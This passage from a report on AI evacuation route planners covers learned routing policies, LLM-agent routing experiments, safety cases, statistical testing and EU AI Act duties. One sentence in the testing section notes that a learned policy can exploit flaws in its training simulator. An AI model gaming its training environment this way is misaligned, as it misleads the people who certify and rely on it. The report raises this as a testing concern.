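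This system followed a fixed rule of sending the nearest available vehicle, not a learned policy. The lesson still applies because a learned policy and its action mask also start from reported positions and loads. Suppose the bus picks up five people at B at minute 18, but the report does not get through. The program still counts four people aboard and six free seats, so it sends the bus to C. The mask allows this, and so does a plan checker that uses the same data. The bus reaches C at minute 38 with one free seat, leaves the group of six behind and returns at minute 50 with nine people instead of 15.

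South West Thames Regional Health Authority's inquiry team concluded that dispatch software must handle vehicle positions that are occasionally wrong. A bus planner could show the age of every report and prompt the driver to confirm the number aboard before changing a route. Dispatchers also need a quick way to correct the record, which the London control room lost on 26 October.

### A planner that learns whether people follow its advice

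A bus driver takes instructions from a dispatcher, but people in their own cars can ignore route advice. In *Learning and Dynamic Route Recommendation Under Unknown Traveler Compliance and Road Conditions*, Guo, Shen and colleagues (2026) train a policy for this situation. Every 15 minutes, it sets what share of the people leaving each area to recommend each route to. People who decline the advice take their usual route to the same destination.

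The chance that someone follows the advice is

$$\pi = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}} , \qquad u = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \Delta + \beta_2 F + \beta_3 \tau + \beta_4 G .$$

Here $\Delta$ is the extra time on the recommended route in quarter-hours, $F$ is how familiar the route is, $\tau$ is how well recent advice has worked, and $G$ is the congestion on the route. Both $F$ and $\tau$ range from 0 to 1. In the tests, the true constant term is −0.2, and the true coefficients on $\Delta$, $F$, $\tau$ and $G$ are −2, 1.1, 1 and −0.7. For an uncongested route with $F = 0.79$ and $\tau = 0.6$, 78% of people follow the advice if the route takes no longer than usual, and 32% do if it takes 15 minutes longer.

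The planner must estimate these coefficients. It starts with 3,000 guesses and, after each period, gives more weight to those that better explain people's choices. Suppose it had only two guesses, that 80% of people follow the advice or that 50% do, and gave them equal weight. If five out of ten people then followed the advice, the probability of the 50% guess would rise to about 90%. The planner learns only from people whose recommended route differs from their usual one, because the others would have driven the same way without the advice.

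The planner estimates road conditions in a similar way. An alarm detects 85% of incidents on a critical road but also goes off in 10% of periods without one. If the planner estimates a 30% chance of an incident, an alarm raises that estimate to 78%. The forecast for the next period is 63%, because incidents can end or begin between periods.

The policy is a small neural network. Its inputs include the number of people waiting, the traffic about to enter each road and the current estimates of compliance and road conditions. Guo and colleagues trained each network on 64,000 simulated evacuations, using a reward that covered the whole three-hour evacuation. The network stays fixed during an evacuation while the estimates it receives change.

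### The tests in Eastern Massachusetts

Guo and colleagues simulated about 5,300 people on part of the highway network of Eastern Massachusetts. All the usual routes share one stretch of road. An incident there multiplies the stretch's empty-road driving time by 3.5 and cuts its capacity to a fifth. A bypass around the stretch normally takes about half a percent longer.

An evacuation's score (lower is better) is the total travel time in hours, plus 20 hours for each person still waiting to leave after three hours and 5 hours for each person still on the road at that point. The short-sighted planners in the table choose the best routes for the people leaving now and ignore those who will leave later.

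| Planner | Average cost | Average cost in the worst 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 3,318 | 3,571 |
| Short-sighted, knows the true compliance coefficients | 3,505 | 3,770 |
| Short-sighted, updates its estimates | 3,529 | 3,803 |
| Static, repeats its first allocation | 3,542 | 3,807 |
| Short-sighted, recomputes with its initial estimates | 3,550 | 3,828 |
| Equal shares for all routes | 7,981 | 15,123 |
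| No guidance | 27,020 | 64,930 |

The learned policy cost 6.3% less than the static plan and 6.0% less than the short-sighted planner that updated its estimates. Replanning with updated estimates but without looking ahead cost only 0.4% less than the static plan, and recomputing without new information cost slightly more.

Learned policies that updated on new information lowered the cost by 2.8% to 3.3% compared with policies trained to work with fixed initial estimates, depending on how good the initial estimates were. In a much smaller network, where Guo and colleagues could calculate the best possible schedule, four of five training runs found it, and its cost was 4% lower than that of the best static plan.

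The 88% saving over no guidance is less convincing, because the simulation produces delays far longer than real drivers would accept before turning round. Driving time in the simulation rises with the fourth power of the ratio of traffic to capacity. If as many cars as the road normally holds enter it during an incident, a stretch that takes one minute when empty takes five and a half hours.

The tests also provide little evidence about planning with poor reports. The alarm was noisy, but at the end of each period the planner received exact driving times for every road, which revealed whether there had been an incident. It also received each driver's chosen route. No incident closed a road completely.

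### People still on the road at the deadline

The three-hour limit in this study is a soft constraint, with a penalty of 5 hours for each person still on the road at the deadline. The learned policy therefore scores better by leaving one more person on the road whenever that saves the others more than 5 hours in total. On average, 203 people missed the deadline with the learned policy, compared with about 230 with the best short-sighted planner. This difference accounts for 70% of the learned policy's saving over that planner.

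Guo and colleagues recalculated the results with other penalties, without retraining the policy. The policy's advantage over the best short-sighted planner grew from 55 hours with no penalty to 319 hours with a penalty of 10 hours per person.

A larger penalty in training might get more people out in time, but no choice of routes could get everyone out in time. People decide for themselves when to leave, and even the shortest route takes about 20 minutes, so anyone who leaves in the last 15 minutes is still driving at the deadline. To make the limit a hard constraint, an authority would need to control when people leave. For example, it could direct people to a nearby refuge instead of onto the road after a certain time.

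### When new instructions do harm

In Guo and colleagues' model, people choose a complete route before they leave, so the planner never has to reverse an instruction. A planner that updates routes while people are driving can send them in one direction and then redirect them in another.

One harm is that drivers lose trust in the advice. In the model, advice counts as good if the recommended route takes at most 5% longer than the usual one. After three periods of bad advice, the performance score falls from 0.6 to 0.31, and the share of people who follow the advice in the earlier example falls from 78% to 73%. The model does not include contradictory instructions, but they probably have a similar effect, because the driver can see that at least one was wrong.

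The other harm is that everyone may take the same clear road and block it. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) uses a game with two roads. If a share $s$ of the drivers takes a road, the trip takes $20 + 80s$ minutes. With three-quarters of the drivers on one road, that road takes 80 minutes and the other takes 40. If a program then sends everyone to the faster road, that road takes 100 minutes, and the next update sends everyone back. With an even split, both roads would take 60 minutes.

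Groups of 50 AI agents, all using the same language model, behaved much like this when they knew only their own past travel times. Almost all of them changed roads every round, and the average trip took 96 minutes. When the agents received a tip naming the less crowded road, the average fell to 64 minutes. When Ezaki and colleagues added a warning that others might follow the tip, about 96% of the agents stayed on the crowded road and the average rose to 95 minutes.

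The experiment is a reason for concern about fleets in which every vehicle runs its own copy of the same planner on the same data. It is not evidence that human drivers would crowd onto one road, because groups of people stayed close to an even split when they received the same tip and warning.

### Ways to keep a plan steady

Requiring a minimum gain before changing the route prevents changes that are hardly worth making. Suppose the estimates for two roads home keep switching between 12 and 13 minutes. A program that changes the route only to save at least three minutes keeps the driver on the same road, but the driver can lose up to three minutes if the other road really is faster.

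The rule needs an exception for hard constraints. In the earlier example, the bus returns from its first trip at minute 37 and the only feasible plan is to stay at the shelter, which looks like a loss of six passengers. A program that always required a gain would send the bus out and bring it back late.

Freezing the next step means a driver always completes the current drive before the route changes. This avoids sudden turns and gives the control room time to check the new plan, but it also delays the response to new information. Suppose the bus leaves the shelter for C at minute 33, and two minutes later the program receives a report of a barrier 11 minutes from the shelter. If the bus turns round at once, it is back at the shelter at minute 37. With the next step frozen, it drives to the barrier and gets back at minute 55. Closures and hard constraints should therefore override the freeze.

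*Routing Around the Queue* (Maglaras, Boustras and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar lock in a simulation with a direct road and a bypass. Roadside units sent new estimates about every two seconds, and a later, less reliable estimate could undo a good diversion. With the lock, a vehicle that had changed its route ignored further updates until the next stretch of road, even if the change was a bad one. In heavy traffic, the lock and two other corrections cut the fleet's carbon dioxide emissions by 3.3% compared with no rerouting. But emissions rose by 10.4% among the vehicles that had started with the bypass as their route, 46% of which were rerouted.

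Splitting the flow sends only some of the vehicles to the free road. In the two-road game, moving a third of the drivers off the crowded road divides the traffic evenly. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) reports a six-month experiment in ten US cities in which Google Maps steered trips away from about 100 congested road segments per city on alternate days. The steering changed the recommended route for fewer than 2% of trips, and speeds on those segments rose by about 2%. The experiment involved everyday traffic, so the gain in an evacuation could be quite different.

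A gradual split is dangerous if a road closes completely. If each update moves a third of the remaining traffic, about 30% is still heading for the closed road after three updates. Guo and colleagues' policy always gives every available route a share of the traffic, so it would also keep sending people to the closed road. The program has to remove a closed road from the list of choices immediately, as an action mask does, and split the traffic only among the remaining roads.

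### Replanning several vehicles together

Suppose two 10-seat buses are at the shelter at minute 15, and only C, with 6 people, and D, with 5, still need a bus. If each bus has its own planner, both planners choose C because it has more people and is closer. One bus collects all 6 people, and the other returns empty because it could not go on to D and get back before minute 69. A planner that assigns both buses sends one to C and the other to D, and they bring back all 11 people.

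Reservations also prevent this duplication. When one bus reserves the group at C, the program removes that group from the other bus's choices. Buses can reserve shelter places in the same way, so that individually valid plans don't together exceed a shelter's capacity.

The order of the reservations matters, though. Suppose the second bus is not free until minute 30. If the first bus reserves C at minute 15, the second has no useful trip left, because it could not return from D before minute 70. The buses again bring only 6 people. If the trips are planned together, the first bus goes to D and returns at minute 55, and the second goes to C and returns at minute 54, so all 11 people reach the shelter.

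Reservations must also expire. In the London control room, selecting an ambulance on the screen made it unavailable to everyone else, and one staff member reportedly reserved ambulances without sending them. But if a reservation expires too soon, a second vehicle may set out for the same people while the first is still on its way.

Roads are harder to reserve because earlier instructions have already filled part of them. Darvishan and Lim include this in their rerouting model. Let $f_a(t)$ be the traffic from the original plan that can still reach road $a$ at time $t$, let $r_a(t)$ be the rerouted traffic, and let $C_a$ be the road's capacity. The plan must satisfy

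$$f_a(t) + r_a(t) \le C_a .$$

If a road can take 100 cars per time step and 70 are already due to arrive, the program can redirect at most 30 to it. Guo and colleagues' planner also counts the people already on their way to each road. However, their simulation lets any number of cars queue without blocking the junction behind them, and it assumes that every destination has room for everyone.

When a program plans vehicles together, one closure can change several drivers' instructions. The program can limit these changes by replanning only the vehicles that share seats, roads or shelter places with the affected vehicle.

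A joint plan also depends on every driver receiving it. Suppose the control room tells the first bus driver to go to D, but the driver does not confirm and may be driving to C under an earlier plan. The second bus can leave the shelter as late as minute 36 and still return from C by minute 60, so the control room has six minutes after the second bus becomes free to find out where the first one is.

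## The tests and the safety argument an authority should ask for

An authority needs evidence about the whole operation, including the people and radios the planner depends on. A planner with an exact action mask, a separate plan checker and fast replanning can still be unsafe if closure reports arrive late or dispatchers can't correct a wrong passenger count.

Engineers in industries such as nuclear power and aviation collect this evidence in a safety case. This is commonly defined as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*). According to Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, safety cases spread after accidents in the 1960s to 1980s. Until then, assurance in industries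 such as energy and transport mostly meant following design rules, and critics argued that this did not make developers assess the safety of the whole system. With a safety case, the reviewer assumes that the system is unsafe until the argument shows otherwise. Usually the developer writes the case, an independent reviewer examines it, and a regulator or senior manager decides.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a true-or-false statement, such as "late returns are rare in a wildfire". A record of 100 simulated missions without a late return is evidence, but it supports the claim only when combined with an argument that the simulated missions resemble missions in a real wildfire.

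### A safety case for the small bus evacuation

For the worked example, the top claim could be that the planner is safe enough to route one 10-seat bus between the shelter S and points A to D during a wildfire, provided the control room receives the passenger count at every stop and news of any closure within five minutes. The authority needs new evidence if the hazard is a flood or if it buys a second bus.

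The authority should define "safe enough" in numbers before testing starts. It could require fewer than one late return in 1,000 missions, and at least as many people brought to safety as with its present method. Without the second requirement, a planner that always kept the bus at the shelter would pass.

The top claim rests on five sub-claims.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
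| The written constraints are correct | Review by drivers, dispatchers and fire officers; sample plans that should pass or fail | The checker accepts a plan that a driver knows to be impossible |
| No plan reaches a driver without passing the checker | Code review; attempts to get round the checker; comparison of approvals with instructions sent | One instruction without a matching approval |
| The control room learns of closures and delays in time | Timed drills; records of past closures | A driver meets a barrier that has been up for more than five minutes |
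| A new plan or the fallback plan reaches the driver within two minutes of a report | Timings with every system under full load | A longer delay, or a fallback plan that is no longer feasible |
| Staff can overrule the planner | Exercises with deliberately wrong plans | Staff accept a wrong plan or cannot replace it in time |

Even specialists can easily make mistakes when writing constraints. In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) tested a simulated delivery vehicle and numbered its situations, with 2 for a collision and 3 for reaching the goal. Their printed safety formulas swap these two numbers, so they require a collision in at least 60% of missions. The results match the intended meaning, so the mistake probably affected only the printed version. Checking the printed formulas against a sample mission that ended in a collision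 would have revealed it.

Plans can get past the checker in ordinary ways. A dispatcher might change a stop by hand after the check, or a driver's terminal might regain its signal and display an old plan. A plan that passed at minute 33 may also be impossible after a closure at minute 34, so every relevant change in the data should trigger a new check. Staff must still be able to send a rejected plan if the checker's map is wrong. The authority could allow this when two people agree and record their reason.

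How soon the driver must learn of a road closure depends on the plan. In the order S-C-S-A-B-S, the bus can still return by minute 60 if the road home from B closes, but only if the driver knows before leaving B. Learning of it five minutes after leaving B delays the bus by ten minutes, so a five-minute reporting delay is acceptable on this drive only if the plan has ten more minutes of spare time.

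Whether staff can overrule the planner depends partly on habit. Hawkins and colleagues ask engineers to account for automation bias, the tendency of people to trust a computer's output too readily. A trainer could measure this bias in an exercise, for example by having the planner propose a trip to D at minute 33 and recording how many dispatchers notice that the bus would return at minute 73.

### Evidence about the learned policy

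Hawkins and colleagues developed AMLAS at the University of York. It has six stages: defining the scope, writing the safety requirements, managing the data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Engineers write part of the safety argument at each stage, and return to an earlier stage if the model fails a requirement.

AMLAS allows engineers to demand less of a learned component when a non-learned component provides protection. This is a strong reason to have a plan checker. If the checker enforces the limits on seats and return time, engineers mainly need evidence that the policy brings enough people to safety and seldom proposes plans that the checker rejects.

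The people who verify the model must be sufficiently independent of its developers and keep their test data secret, because developers who know the test cases may fix those cases without solving the general problem. AMLAS was written mainly for models that learn from a fixed set of examples, whereas a bus planner learns by trial and reward. For systems that learn this way, Imrie and colleagues replace AMLAS's separate data sets with a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan hidden from the developers.

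AMLAS covers only the learned component and takes the safety requirements for the whole system as given. York's SACE guidance covers the whole system and its surroundings, and Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems* describes its eight stages. The authority needs both levels, because a perfect policy cannot make up for a radio that does not work.

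### How much a run of successes proves

Suppose a planner has a probability $q$ of breaking a hard constraint in any one mission. If the missions are independent, the probability that $N$ test missions all succeed is $(1-q)^N$. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, use this to find the highest failure rate that the tests have not ruled out. For a confidence of $1-\alpha$, that rate satisfies

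$$(1-q)^N = \alpha , \qquad \text{so} \qquad q = 1-\alpha^{1/N} \approx \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{N} .$$

At 95% confidence, $\alpha$ is 0.05 and the logarithm is almost exactly 3, so the limit is about $3/N$.

| Missions without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Lischka and Kulcsár's reacting planner had no late returns in 100 test problems, but its true rate under those test conditions could be close to 3%. A planner that is late in 3% of missions would complete 100 missions without a late return about one time in twenty. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 missions without a late return at 95% confidence, and about 4,600 at 99%.

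Nuclear engineers have used this kind of test for decades. To support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 1,000, they ran the computer-based protection system at England's Sizewell B power station through 5,000 simulated emergencies. *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for inspectors at the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, highly recommends statistical testing and generally calls for 95% to 99% confidence. It treats 1 in 10,000 as the lowest failure rate that anyone can currently justify for a single computer-based safety system. A vendor who claims a lower rate for a bus planner should have to explain why the planner's failures are easier to rule out than those of a reactor protection system.

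The calculation requires that the tests detect every failure and that none occur. Bishop and Povyakalo note that when a nuclear protection system fails a test, its developers correct the software and start testing again from zero. Testing should also start again when developers retrain a planner, because the new policy may fail where the old one succeeded.

The missions must also be independent. If ten buses drive on each of 300 simulated days and one slowdown affects all ten, the 3,000 bus trips may provide little more evidence than 300 independent tests. The limit would then be 1% instead of 0.1%.

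### Why averages hide rare closures

The test missions must also contain each kind of situation about as often as real missions do. Bishop and Povyakalo give an example with 3,000 failure-free tests in five classes, one of which has only 6 tests. Suppose that in this class a road closes behind the bus. If such closures occur in 0.2% of real missions, as in the tests, the failure rate is below 0.1% at 95% confidence. If they occur in 10.2%, this upper limit on the failure rate rises to 4%.

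For closures behind the bus, 6 successes rule out only failure rates above 39%, and 39% of 10.2% is about 4%. The other 2,994 tests contain no information about these closures.

Adding 300 tests in the rare class keeps the limit at about 0.2% even if any one of the five classes becomes ten percentage points more common. Adding 300 in every class keeps it at 0.1%. An authority that doesn't know how often roads will close should therefore ask for hundreds of closure tests, even if closures have been rare so far, because they can become common, as they were for most of the Camp Fire evacuation.

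Imrie and colleagues' delivery vehicle had a similar problem. It had to reach a goal before its energy ran out, while avoiding an obstacle and eight unsafe zones. The developers, and then a separate team, tested it from random starting positions. The separate team also ran 250 tests in which the vehicle started close to the obstacle.

| | Requirement | Developers' 1,000 tests | 500 independent tests | 250 tests near the obstacle |
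|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | at least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average time in unsafe zones | at most 20 steps | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Collisions | at most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle met all three requirements in the random tests but only one of them near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues advise revising the training and test plans.

Even the passed tests are weaker evidence than they appear. The original requirement limited the vehicle to 20 steps in an unsafe zone, but the tests measured the average over all missions. That average was 15.5, which could still include many missions far above 20. In the developers' tests, the 95% confidence interval for the rate of reaching the goal was about 57% to 63%, so those results do not establish that the true rate is at least 60%.

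### A test programme in six steps

An authority should begin with the cheapest tests and let people board a bus only after the planner has passed the others.

Testing starts with the checker because most of the safety argument depends on it. In the worked example, a tester can try all 316 plans that visit one or more of the four points at most once each, with or without returns to S in between. Only 24 of them respect both the 10 seats and the 60 minutes. Two of the 24, S-A-S-D-S and S-D-S-A-S, end at exactly minute 60, so a checker that wrongly treats "by minute 60" as "before minute 60" would reject them. The tester also needs plans outside these 316, such as S-C-S-C-S, which fetches the same people twice.

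With 100 points, there are too many plans to test them all. But a checker is a short program, so a specialist can try to prove mathematically that every plan it accepts meets the written constraints. Neither the proof nor the exhaustive test can show that the constraints and the map are right.

The second step is to run thousands of missions in a simulator that the developers did not use for training. A policy can learn to exploit errors in its training simulator, such as a road on which traffic never slows down, and a test in the same simulator would not expose this. Hawkins and colleagues require evidence that a test simulator represents the real environment. For buses, testers can compare simulated driving times with recorded ones, especially from days with storms or serious accidents. Testers can use these missions to estimate a failure rate with a confidence limit, but not to find problems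 that the simulator leaves out, such as slow boarding.

The next tests should use difficult situations chosen on purpose. In the worked example, ten roads connect the shelter and the four points. Closing one road at any minute of the hour gives 600 cases, and closing two gives 162,000. At the speed of Lischka and Kulcsár's 20-point planner, a laptop could compute one new plan for every case in less than two hours total. Testers should also slow all drives together, in steps up to 50%. They should add people at the stops, because Lischka and Kulcsár tested only decreases. Another test should cut off all messages from the bus for ten minutes.

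A fire can cause all these problems at once, so some tests should combine them. The results show which situations the planner can't handle, and whether the driver still receives a usable fallback plan. The share of failures doesn't estimate the real failure rate, because the testers chose difficult cases on purpose. In some cases no plan could succeed, for example when the road from C closes while the bus is there. An exact solver can identify these cases, so the authority doesn't blame the planner for them.

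In the fourth step, testers replay past disasters. The Camp Fire records show when individual roads closed and reopened. The planner should receive each closure when the control room heard of it, which may be much later than the closure time investigators worked out afterwards. A replay tests the planner on a real combination of closures that a simulator's programmer might not have imagined. But it can't show how traffic would have changed if the buses had taken other roads, and there are too few well-documented disasters to calculate a failure rate. Developers may also have trained the planner on the best-known ones.

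After that, the planner can run on live data while human planners make all the decisions. Hawkins and colleagues call this a shadow deployment. The authority can see how late the reports arrive, how many plans the checker rejects and where the planner's output differs from the dispatchers' plans. This doesn't show what would have happened if drivers had followed the planner's output. Real evacuations are rare, so most of the data will come from drills and everyday bus traffic.

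The authority should record the program's output before anyone corrects it. The London ambulance system, for example, failed when staff could no longer correct its errors from paper records.

Field exercises with real buses, drivers and radios come last. ONR expects people who had no part in a system's specification, design or manufacture to devise its demonstration on site. In a bus exercise, these people would decide which road to block and which radio to switch off, without telling the control room. Exercises show how long boarding takes and whether drivers understand a changed instruction. They can't reproduce fear or smoke, and there will always be too few of them to establish a low failure rate, since ten exercises without a failure are still consistent with a true failure rate of 26%.

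The first real uses should also have safeguards. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a six-month hospital trial in which a program proposes diagnoses and doctors make the decisions. A dispatcher could similarly approve each bus plan, but the authority would have to include the approval time in its tests.

### What to measure

A vendor should report the violation rate for each hard constraint with its confidence interval. If a planner is late in 15 of 100 missions, for example, the 95% interval runs from about 9% to 24%. The vendor should also report the longest delay, because the rate counts a bus that is one minute late the same as one that is 40 minutes late.

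An authority should measure the time to a new plan from the closure until the driver confirms the new instruction. A vendor who reports only computing time leaves out almost all of the delay. The slowest 1% of cases matter more than the average because a single late instruction can trap a bus.

The rejection rate is the share of proposed plans that the checker rejects. A high rate means the authority will often depend on its fallback plan. If the rate rises during an operation, conditions may have moved away from those in training, or the planner and the checker may be using different data.

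An authority should ask for the number of people left behind in each district, because planners that maximize the total number evacuated favour people who are easy to reach. In Lischka and Kulcsár's half-hour tests, people close to the shelter were more likely to get a place on a bus than people further away. A planner can therefore achieve a good overall quota without sending any bus to a distant district.

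People with limited mobility can lose out in the same way. Suppose one of the four people at A uses a wheelchair that takes up three seats. The group at A then needs 6 seats and no longer fits on the bus with the group at B. The best plan is now S-B-S-C-S, which brings 11 people and leaves A behind. The overall quota falls from 75% to 55%, but for wheelchair users it is zero. Lischka and Kulcsár's model can give a group more seats or more weight in the objective, but they count all evacuees equally in their tests and leave buses with space for special needs to future work. An authority could make the stop at A compulsory, but the bus would then bring only 10 people in total.

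### What to compare the planner with

These measures mean little without a comparison. Comparing the planner with a simple greedy rule shows whether the authority needs a learned planner at all, and comparing it with an exact solver shows how much better a plan could be. Both must receive the same map and reports as the planner, at the same moments, and work under the same time limits. If the planner may compute a new plan at every stop, the greedy rule and the solver must be allowed to do so too.

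Lischka and Kulcsár also suggest giving the solver the driving times and passenger numbers that actually occurred. No real planner could know these in advance, so the result is an upper bound on how many people a planner could save. Suppose that on a difficult day the planner saves 10 people, the solver given the same reports saves 11, and the solver given the actual values saves 15. Better planning would then have saved one more person, and better information up to four more.

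The tests must also be hard enough to show differences between planners. In problems with 200 pickup points, three buses and one hour, Lischka and Kulcsár's planner evacuated 70% of people, compared with 62% for the greedy rule. With six buses and two hours, both evacuated everyone, so a vendor who tests only with plenty of buses can hide a planner's weaknesses.

The comparison should also include the authority's present method. Lee and colleagues point out that many AI systems replace a human or automated process that nobody formally certified. A planner that is no worse than the present method may therefore still be unsafe, so the authority also needs the fixed limit on late returns.

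### Looking for reasons the argument may fail

Engineers use the term "defeater" for a reason that a safety argument may fail. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a claim that a drone can fly safely in the current wind. One defeater is that there may be unexpected turbulence higher up.

Gohar and colleagues reviewed 46 papers and found that engineers record defeaters inconsistently, often without the reasons for raising or dismissing them. Some defeaters are so vague that they amount to "unless it doesn't work". The researchers therefore propose a standard card with six questions. For the bus planner, a card about late closure reports could look like this.

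| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What? | The control room may not learn of closures within five minutes, because fire can destroy the phone mast that patrols rely on |
| Why? | All the timed drills took place with working phones, and the argument assumes that roads and phones fail independently |
| Who? | A radio engineer and a fire officer raised it |
| When? | During an operation, if the fire reaches the ridge |
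| Where? | All roads north of A |
| How? | Patrols carry satellite phones, and the planner treats a road as closed if nobody has confirmed it open for ten minutes |

The last entry should also list the remaining risks. A road can still close just after a patrol has confirmed it open. The ten-minute rule may keep a bus at the shelter when the road is clear, so people stay behind.

In one of Gohar and colleagues' examples, a drone combines three kinds of sensors to detect other aircraft. The safety argument was based on the assumption that several sensors are more reliable than one. But the sensors can disagree in glare or radar clutter, and the drone then switches between avoiding an aircraft and ignoring it. This happened in 15 of 100 test missions. Combining badly calibrated sensors can also make the errors worse. A safety argument that relies on a bus planner and a separate checker has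 the same weakness if both use the same outdated map.

Little evidence supports the cards so far. Gohar and colleagues describe two case studies but have not yet tested whether the cards help reviewers find more problems.

### The danger of false confidence

Some safety researchers argue that safety cases give a false sense of assurance, because an adequate one is very hard to write and just as hard to review. Buhl and colleagues report this criticism and acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work. Such evidence is hard to collect when accidents are rare. Most practitioners consider safety cases effective, but they might believe that even if the cases only made them feel safer.

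Lists of defeaters can also mislead. Gohar and colleagues warn of "defeater hacking", in which a team records many minor objections and leaves out the serious ones. For example, a vendor could record twenty objections about screen layouts and none about the map.

Buhl and colleagues argue that writing the safety argument down helps developers and outsiders find its weaknesses. An authority that buys a planner based on a demonstration also relies on assumptions about phones, maps and drivers, but nobody has listed them. This is a good reason to prefer a written argument to a bare test report. It is less convincing for a small town with nobody who can review the argument, which would do better to share an independent reviewer with its neighbours.

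The reviewer needs the raw test records and enough time to run new tests. The contract could guarantee payment whatever the result, so that the reviewer has no financial reason to approve a weak case. ONR's guide also contains a precaution that doesn't depend on the quality of the safety argument. Where the most important safety functions need two different systems and one is computer-based, the other should work without a computer. For a bus evacuation, that could be a printed fallback plan and a radio channel that drivers have practised using.

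A safety case also goes out of date. Lee and colleagues note that AI systems change after approval, sometimes because an outside supplier updates a model without notice. The authority should list in advance the changes that suspend its approval, such as a retrained policy, a new map supplier, a different type of bus or another shelter.

Some assumptions can fail within minutes, so Hawkins and colleagues require monitoring during operation and a prepared response. Their example is a self-driving car approved only for daylight, which hands control to a human driver when the light fades. For the bus planner, the trigger could be a closure report that took longer than five minutes to arrive. Dispatchers would then stop sending the bus on new trips and bring it home by a road that a patrol has just confirmed open.

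## Legal duties and present use by emergency authorities

EU and US federal rules require testing, monitoring and human oversight for many AI systems that direct emergency services. Neither set of rules limits how often a bus may return late or how long replanning may take, so an authority that wants such limits must write them into its contracts. In published accounts from 2026, emergency agencies use AI mainly to detect fires and interpret data.

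### Which planners count as high-risk in the EU

The EU's AI Act, published in 2024, places special duties on "high-risk" systems, and its Annex III lists the high-risk uses. One entry covers AI that classifies emergency calls, or that dispatches or prioritises emergency first response services such as police, firefighters and medical aid. Another covers safety components used in managing and operating road traffic.

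The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives examples for both entries. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but it expects national regulators to follow them. Applying the guidelines to three kinds of planner suggests the following results.

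| Tool | Dispatch entry | Road-traffic entry |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses which ambulance answers a call | Covered | Not covered |
| Routes evacuation buses during a fire | Probably covered | Probably not covered |
| Used only before an emergency, for example to choose the size of a bus fleet | Outside the entry or exempt | Not covered |

Rautenstrauß and Schiffer's learned policy would clearly be high-risk if an ambulance service in the EU used it to assign vehicles to calls.

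The bus router's status is less certain because the Act does not define emergency first response services, and each member state designates its own. The European Commission writes in its guidelines that these services may include organisations that provide search, rescue and evacuation. A fire service that sends buses into a burning district would then be dispatching a first response service. A coach company that moves people two days before a storm might not count as one, because the guidelines associate these services with immediate help in dangerous situations.

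A program that only forecasts where a fire might spread is outside the dispatch entry. A tool that helps commanders station firefighters ahead of a probable fire falls within it, but the Commission considers it exempt because its output is preparatory and people evaluate that output before deciding. The exemption is narrow, and in another Commission example, a wildfire system that clearly recommends where to send staff is high-risk even though people make the final decision. A planner that calculates in spring how many buses a town needs would probably be exempt, but it would probably lose the exemption if the vendor also offered it for choosing routes during a fire.

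The road-traffic entry covers an AI system only if it directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure and a member state has designated the system's user, such as a road authority, as a critical entity under a separate directive. A bus router does not meet the first condition because it protects passengers rather than roads. Route guidance for cars, like the planner by Guo and colleagues, comes closer to meeting it. The Commission counts a system that adjusts traffic lights as a safety component, but not one that only analyses traffic flow. If a designated road authority used a planner to control traffic lights during an evacuation, the planner would probably be covered.

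The high-risk class depends on what a system is for, so vendors can't avoid it just by having a dispatcher approve every plan. Selling the planner in parts doesn't avoid it either, because if a fire forecaster, a routing policy and a messaging program together influence who gets help, the Commission assesses them as one system.

### What the EU duties mean for a bus planner

Most of the duties fall on the provider, usually the company that develops the system. Article 9 of the Act requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life and to test the system before release. The tests must use measures and probability thresholds that are set in advance and suit the system's purpose. For a bus planner, a threshold could be fewer than one late return in 1,000 missions.

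Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and the provider must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. "Accuracy" has no obvious meaning for a route planner. A vendor could truthfully report that 100% of its plans are feasible under the planner's own estimates. That figure would count the 57-minute plan in the worked example as feasible, even though it has a 15% risk of a late return under shared delays. An authority should therefore ask for the rate of late returns under realistic delays.

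Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically, and the authority that uses it must normally keep these logs for at least six months. A useful log for a bus planner would contain each plan, the data used to make it, the plan checker's result and the approval time. If a bus returned late, investigators could then tell whether the cause was a bad plan or a late report of a road closure.

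Under Article 14, people must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. The authority must assign this oversight to people with the necessary training and the power to act.

These duties do not apply yet. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the uses in Annex III, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved it to 2 December 2027, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A provider that follows an official EU standard can presume it meets the corresponding legal duty. The standards bodies missed two deadlines and had published only one such standard, on quality management, by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month.

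Some planners will have longer to comply. Modulos, a company that sells AI governance software, explains that high-risk systems already on the market before the new date are exempt until their design changes significantly. Systems used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. A city that buys a planner in November 2027 could use it for more than two and a half years before the duties apply. This could also discourage the city from making a major improvement, because the improved planner would have to comply at once.

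### What the rules for US federal agencies require

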